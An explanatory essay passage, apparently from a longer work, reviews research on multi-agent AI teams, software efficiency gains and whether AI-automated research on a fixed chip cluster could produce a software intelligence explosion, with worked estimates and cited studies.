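Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT ran the largest controlled comparison of teams with single agents (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025). An agent here is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. The researchers tested nine models on six kinds of task, for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of team, all with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In the first kind of team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

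| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

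The percentages for teams are changes relative to one agent. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse.

Teams helped most where the work could be split into separate parts. In financial analysis, separate agents could study the news, a company's official filings and its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. A single agent might look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. This used up tokens without helping a third agent do the work.

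Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This was their most robust result, but it was based on only six kinds of task. For two of them, each combination covered just 20 problems, so individual scores could be off by about 20 percentage points. When several agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs, they succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time overall, against 46.6 per cent for a single agent. The program neither took a vote nor checked the outputs, so this result is not evidence against repeated attempts in general.

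*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well or better, except when the experimenters made it harder for the agent to use the text it had been given. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams did 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than their expert member, even when they knew which member was the expert. The agents compromised between their views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also reduced the damage a hostile member could do.

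Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and argued that many apparent gains from teamwork come from extra attempts. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 of the comparisons, but in 53 of those they did no better than repeated sampling. Against methods that used repeated sampling or a matching budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In the 14 combinations where a vote among five agents' first answers raised accuracy from a single run's 67.0 per cent to 74.7 per cent, letting the same agents debate took more computation and raised it to only 71.5 per cent.

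A simple model explains how discussion can make a group worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy becomes right with probability c, and a right copy becomes wrong with probability d. The share of copies that are right then moves towards

c/(c + d)

If c is 30 per cent and d is 10 per cent, that share is 75 per cent, so a group that starts with 60 per cent right improves and one that starts with 90 per cent right gets worse. This assumes that c and d do not depend on how many others are right, which is unlikely to hold exactly in a real debate.

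Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that copies with the same evidence cannot gain information by talking to one another. They may still reason better, since discussion is one way to use more computing on a problem. Copies with different evidence can gain a lot. If three copies each have one binary digit and the question is whether the sum is odd, any two of them can only guess, but all three together can work out the answer. Copies do not always achieve this gain. In an experiment that split the evidence between copies of an open-weight model, the debating team scored below random guessing.

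These studies have two limits that matter for an AGI's first cluster. First, most of them give teams and single agents the same number of tokens, but a single copy could never use all the tokens a cluster can produce. One copy of the example model writes at most 180 tokens per second, while the cluster can produce 100 million. Once one copy is running at full speed, the other chips can run more copies, so a team is worth running even if it uses its tokens inefficiently. Second, the teams were tiny, with at most nine agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and used models that developers had mainly trained to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will replace today's elaborate instructions with training in teamwork. If so, the results from 2025 and early 2026 probably understate what later teams can do.

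### Teams that have succeeded

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a proof, found by a team of AI agents, of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way. This often fails in number systems that also include the square root of a negative number, and a structure called the class group measures how far factorization is from being unique. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups, including that, for each odd prime, a certain part of the class group would have an average size of exactly 2.

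Mathematicians proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971. For 5, they had not even shown that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). In a 191-page main paper, the agents proved that this average is 2. A 70-page second paper proves a related result for the prime 3. The system, called Cogentic, coordinates several agents that run on an internal version of Gemini 4. It also wrote versions of the main theorems that passed the Lean proof checker. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and used another mathematical agent, Aletheia 2.

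A week earlier, Google had posted six papers in a single day, all produced by Cogentic. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that people contributed only the initial prompt. One paper improves on the best proven method for factoring whole numbers, which dated from 1992.

Cogentic's results show that teams of agents can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. It is unclear how much of the success came from teamwork, because Google has not published a comparison with one copy of the same model given as long to think. Mathematics also suits teams unusually well, because agents can try many approaches, Lean can reject the wrong ones, and a long proof divides into smaller statements that different agents can prove separately.

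OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI agents in everyday research up to mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

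OpenAI's report doesn't show whether researchers' spending grew faster than the hours that agents ran. It says that agents ran for less time than people worked until June, but gives no figure for March. The investor Tunguz calculated that the median researcher's daily spending had risen about 40-fold since late March, from $14, and wrote that this had bought only three times the work-hours. That comparison is mistaken, because the threefold figure is the ratio of agent time to human time in August (3.1), not growth since March.

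Running time is also a poor measure of finished work. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, 4.1 times as much total labour would only double the pace of research at λ = 0.5. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing may become a tighter limit, as Amdahl's law would predict.

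### Why copies might cooperate better than people

Human organizations lose much of their effort to problems that copies could avoid. A company must find suitable workers, train each one separately, and supervise people whose interests differ from its own. The operator of an AGI could pass a newly learned skill to every copy exactly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience and then run as many copies of it as the work required. They caution that sharing experience has limits, because an agent can learn less from a record of another agent's decisions than from making those decisions itself.

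Genewein and colleagues also expect copies to need less hierarchy, because they can communicate so quickly. An AGI running a company could in a sense talk to every employee. In the running example it could not do so literally, because 500-token reports from ten million copies would total 5 billion tokens, and holding them in working memory at 2.5 MB per token would take more than the entire cluster's memory. But if each coordinator read the reports of 100 copies, four levels of coordinators would be enough, making up about 1 per cent of the copies. Human managers who each supervised ten people would need seven levels for the same number.

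Giving copies identical goals prevents some conflicts but not all. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model had the same goal of getting a program to work, but they overwrote one another's files because each lacked information about what the others were doing. Results were better when the copies were assigned subtasks, which suggests that a shared plan or a good coordinator can fix much of this problem.

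Being identical also has a drawback. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups gain much of their collective intelligence from members who specialize in different things, and nobody yet knows how far copies of one model can do the same. Operators can give copies different instructions, evidence or further training, which should make them less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. But the more their training differs, the harder it is to pass a skill directly from one to another.

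## How much more the same chips could do with better software

An AGI that cannot get more chips can still improve the software on the ones it has. It could keep the chips busier, run each copy of itself with less arithmetic, or train a better model with the same amount of computation.

### Keeping the chips busy

Epoch AI assumes that the chips running OpenAI's models do useful work at 5 to 30 per cent of their peak rate. Working at the full peak rate would multiply their output by about 3 to 20. The cluster in the running example works at 20 per cent, so its output could rise fivefold. Training has less room for improvement, since at 40 per cent utilization it could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

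Most of that gain is out of reach because a chip must reread the data stored about each copy's text for every new token. Suppose a newer design of the example model stores 0.25 MB per token, and each copy is working on 10,000 tokens. An H100 needs 0.75 milliseconds to read those 2.5 GB, but only 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. However many copies share the chip, its arithmetic units can work at most 27 per cent of the time, which is only a third better than 20 per cent. An AGI could use the spare arithmetic for training or for reading documents, which need less memory traffic. It could also design a model that stores less about each token, but it would have to train it.

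Gains of this kind eventually run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a calculation already running at half its maximum speed can at most double in speed. Speeding up only one part of a system also helps less and less, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to cause "growth spurts" that stall once the unimproved parts take up most of the computing.

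### Running each copy on less arithmetic

Four-bit parameters would halve the data an H100 reads but would not speed up its arithmetic. A sparse model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model the same size, but it might need more parameters to be as capable.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 per cent of the computing used to train the larger model, but running a model of that size still takes about 60 per cent as much computing as running the larger one. The 3 per cent excludes the computing used to train the larger model, but an AGI's developer would already have done that training, since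 the AGI itself could be the larger model.

Prices show how fast these methods have improved together. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of software, they looked only at models that anyone can download, which many companies serve at thin profit margins, and divided out the fall in chip prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. At that rate, the example cluster could run 30 million copies after a year instead of 10 million, each as capable as before.

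Price declines varied widely around the average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Genewein and colleagues cite another study that found an average fall of 13-fold a year since 2023, which again includes the effects of cheaper chips and price competition. The cost of running the leading models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the improvement in GPQA-Diamond scores was associated with higher spending. On a fixed cluster, an AGI could get that half only by using more computation per copy and running fewer copies.

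### Training a better model with the same computing

Researchers measure progress in training by how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same ability. Epoch AI lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and one of the 3-fold estimates has a range of 1.5 to 64. Epoch's own guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The estimates vary partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Many estimates are also based on the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Because that assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of the estimates.

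The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, got higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less computing than any before them, and found that the computing needed for a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is the rate at which followers catch up, and they can learn from the leading models' outputs, whereas the first AGI would have no better model to learn from.

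Much of the progress may come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), from experience and without detailed measurements. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text written by other models. If Millidge is right, an AGI could keep improving on a fixed cluster by writing its own training data. The example cluster could write 4 trillion tokens, enough to train the example model, in about 11 hours. It is much less certain that this text would teach the next model anything new.

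Other progress may depend on growing computing budgets. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together these inventions reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10, and the team estimated that everything else contributed less than another factor of 10, so small models became less than 100 times as efficient.

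Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, it was 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3×10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the typical size of notable training runs in 2023 gives a 3,360-fold gain from all the inventions together. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. This is a very long extrapolation, from experiments that stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP to training runs of about 10²³.

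An AGI's cluster would be large enough to benefit from inventions like the transformer. But if efficiency rose mainly because training runs grew, it would rise more slowly once they stopped growing. If only the other 12 per cent of the gains continued, efficiency would rise by about 14 per cent a year instead of tripling. That is too pessimistic, because a new design as good as the transformer would help even at a fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. With a fixed cluster, they would have had reason to look for other methods.

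### What AI has contributed so far

The documented efficiency gains from AI's own work vary widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. About 70 such savings would double the speed of training. OpenAI's fast version of GPT-6 Astra runs up to eight times as fast as the standard one, partly because the company's models improved its chip software.

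Most other evidence concerns the output of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, which is probably too high. In April 2026 that model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* looks at finished code instead of opinions. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed work that took very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days in mid-2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. None of these figures measures how much more efficient the resulting models became.

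### When improvements speed up further improvements

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask what happens when AI does all the research and the chips stay the same. Better software lets the chips run more or better researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

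2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. The table assumes that the first takes 30 days.

| r | Each doubling takes | Next three doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 41, 55, 74 |
| 1 | as long as the last | 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% less time than the last | 19, 12, 7.6 |

If r stayed at 3, the formula would give infinite efficiency after 81 days, so r would have to fall at some point. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in ten months.

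In the economists' equation for research, r equals λ/β. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy give 1/3.1, or about 0.3. For software, r seems to be higher. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, they guess that r is between 1 and 4 for current AI. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. The allowances are large and rest on judgement, so the evidence does not settle whether r is above or below 1.

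Cunningham and colleagues used data on recent models to test whether progress already sustains itself. They measured ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which tripling training compute adds about 7 points. Assuming an r of 1, they found that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if productivity rose fourfold in that time, the gain per point was only about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, it was a little over 4 per cent. On these figures, AI research was still short of the 15 per cent threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

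### Do the researchers need more chips?

New training methods usually have to be tested, which requires chips. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. If an AGI adds millions of researchers but no chips, those researchers may soon be idle while they wait for test results.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing budgets for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used more chips per employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in chips per employee for each 1 per cent change in relative prices. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed number of chips eventually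 limits research, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computing alike. It fell to about zero when they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, which would make extra researchers useless without extra chips. The data cannot show which assumption is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024.

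Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing a weight of two thirds in research and researchers a weight of one third. In their figures, software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, computing 3.7-fold and the number of researchers 2.3-fold. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in the inputs gives an r of 0.96. But if only the number of researchers can grow, doubling their number raises the total input by 26 per cent, and the effective r falls to about 0.3.

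In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with the software, and Ho and Whitfill's figure returns to 0.96. Davidson also points out that software kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This answers the objection that only experiments of that size count and that a fixed cluster can never run more of them. It is a strong reply to the most pessimistic model, though it doesn't show that progress could become many times faster.

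Davidson also works out how much faster research could go with unlimited researchers. In the usual formula,

speed = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of computing and L the amount of thinking, both equal to 1 today, and α is the weight on computing. The parameter ρ is 0 when the elasticity of substitution is 1 and negative when it is lower. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term containing L shrinks to zero and the speed approaches α^(1/ρ). The table uses Davidson's α of one half.

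| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |

Writers at Epoch AI had suggested using the value of ρ for American manufacturing, about −0.4. Davidson finds the resulting limit of six implausibly low. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and remove waste from every program. A factory has few comparable options, and studies of factories measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. The limit also depends heavily on α, the weight given to computing. With ρ at −0.4, an α of two thirds gives a limit of less than 3, and an α of one fifth gives 56.

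The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new chips, at 10 to 40 per cent. An Epoch AI article predicts strong bottlenecks but still puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15 per cent.

### Three uses for one cluster

Running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training a successor all need the same chips. If computing for experiments has a weight of two thirds, the best split is two thirds of the research chips for experiments and one third for the AI researchers. The example cluster would then run about 3 million copies of the AI researcher at human speed.

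Those copies would have very few experiments to share. Training the example model takes the whole cluster 33 hours, so a test a thousandth of that size would take it two minutes. Two thirds of the cluster could run about 480 such tests a day, which is one a day for every 7,000 copies. Tests this small can be informative, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs less than a thousandth of its size. But most of the copies would have to work on things that need no training run, such as faster chip software, or spend a very long time planning each test.

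Nothing else can run while training the successor uses the whole cluster. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times the computing. That would keep the cycle from slowing down, but the model would be less capable than one that used the whole gain.

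### Capacity as a separate limit

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats self-improvement somewhat like an epidemic. Its reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Faster research alone does not change R, and even unlimited research speed cannot multiply a gain by more than R per development cycle. If R were 1.5 and each cycle took six months, a small lead would grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year.

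In the model, σ rises as a line of research is used up, so R eventually falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. The time from AGI to superintelligence in the paper's scenarios ranges from 72 years without feedback to less than six months with the strongest feedback. The inputs are illustrative, so the scenarios show only how much this time depends on the strength of the feedback.

Physical capacity limits what developers can deploy but does not change R. In the cases where the stock of chips could grow, this limit had no effect when the available computing was eight times what AGI needed. It delayed superintelligence when the available computing was twice what AGI needed, and delayed AGI as well when it was three quarters. The paper assumes that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing as AGI. On a fixed cluster with eight times what AGI needs, software would have to cut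 that requirement by a factor of 12.5, which would take about 2.3 years if efficiency improved threefold a year.

### How high the ceiling could be

There must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for it to be just above human level, since people were merely the first animals clever enough to do science. They also note that training an AGI will probably take far more computation than a person uses while growing up.

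The running example gives a rough estimate of that gap. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. The cluster performs 3.5×10²⁶ in 100 days, or about 370 times as much. If training an AGI took all 100 days, a method that learned as efficiently as a person could train an equally capable one on the same cluster in under seven hours. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed puts the ratio anywhere from 4 to 37,000. The comparison also ignores evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before any learning began. The best possible learner could be far more efficient than a brain.

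A 370-fold gain is about eight and a half doublings. If the first took a month, all of them would take about eleven weeks at an r of 3 and nearly three years at an r of 0.7. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would pack more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would pack in more than ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain and ten years is a 10-billion-fold gain. Nobody knows how to calculate the least computing that a given ability requires, so nobody can independently check whether either gain is possible on a fixed cluster.
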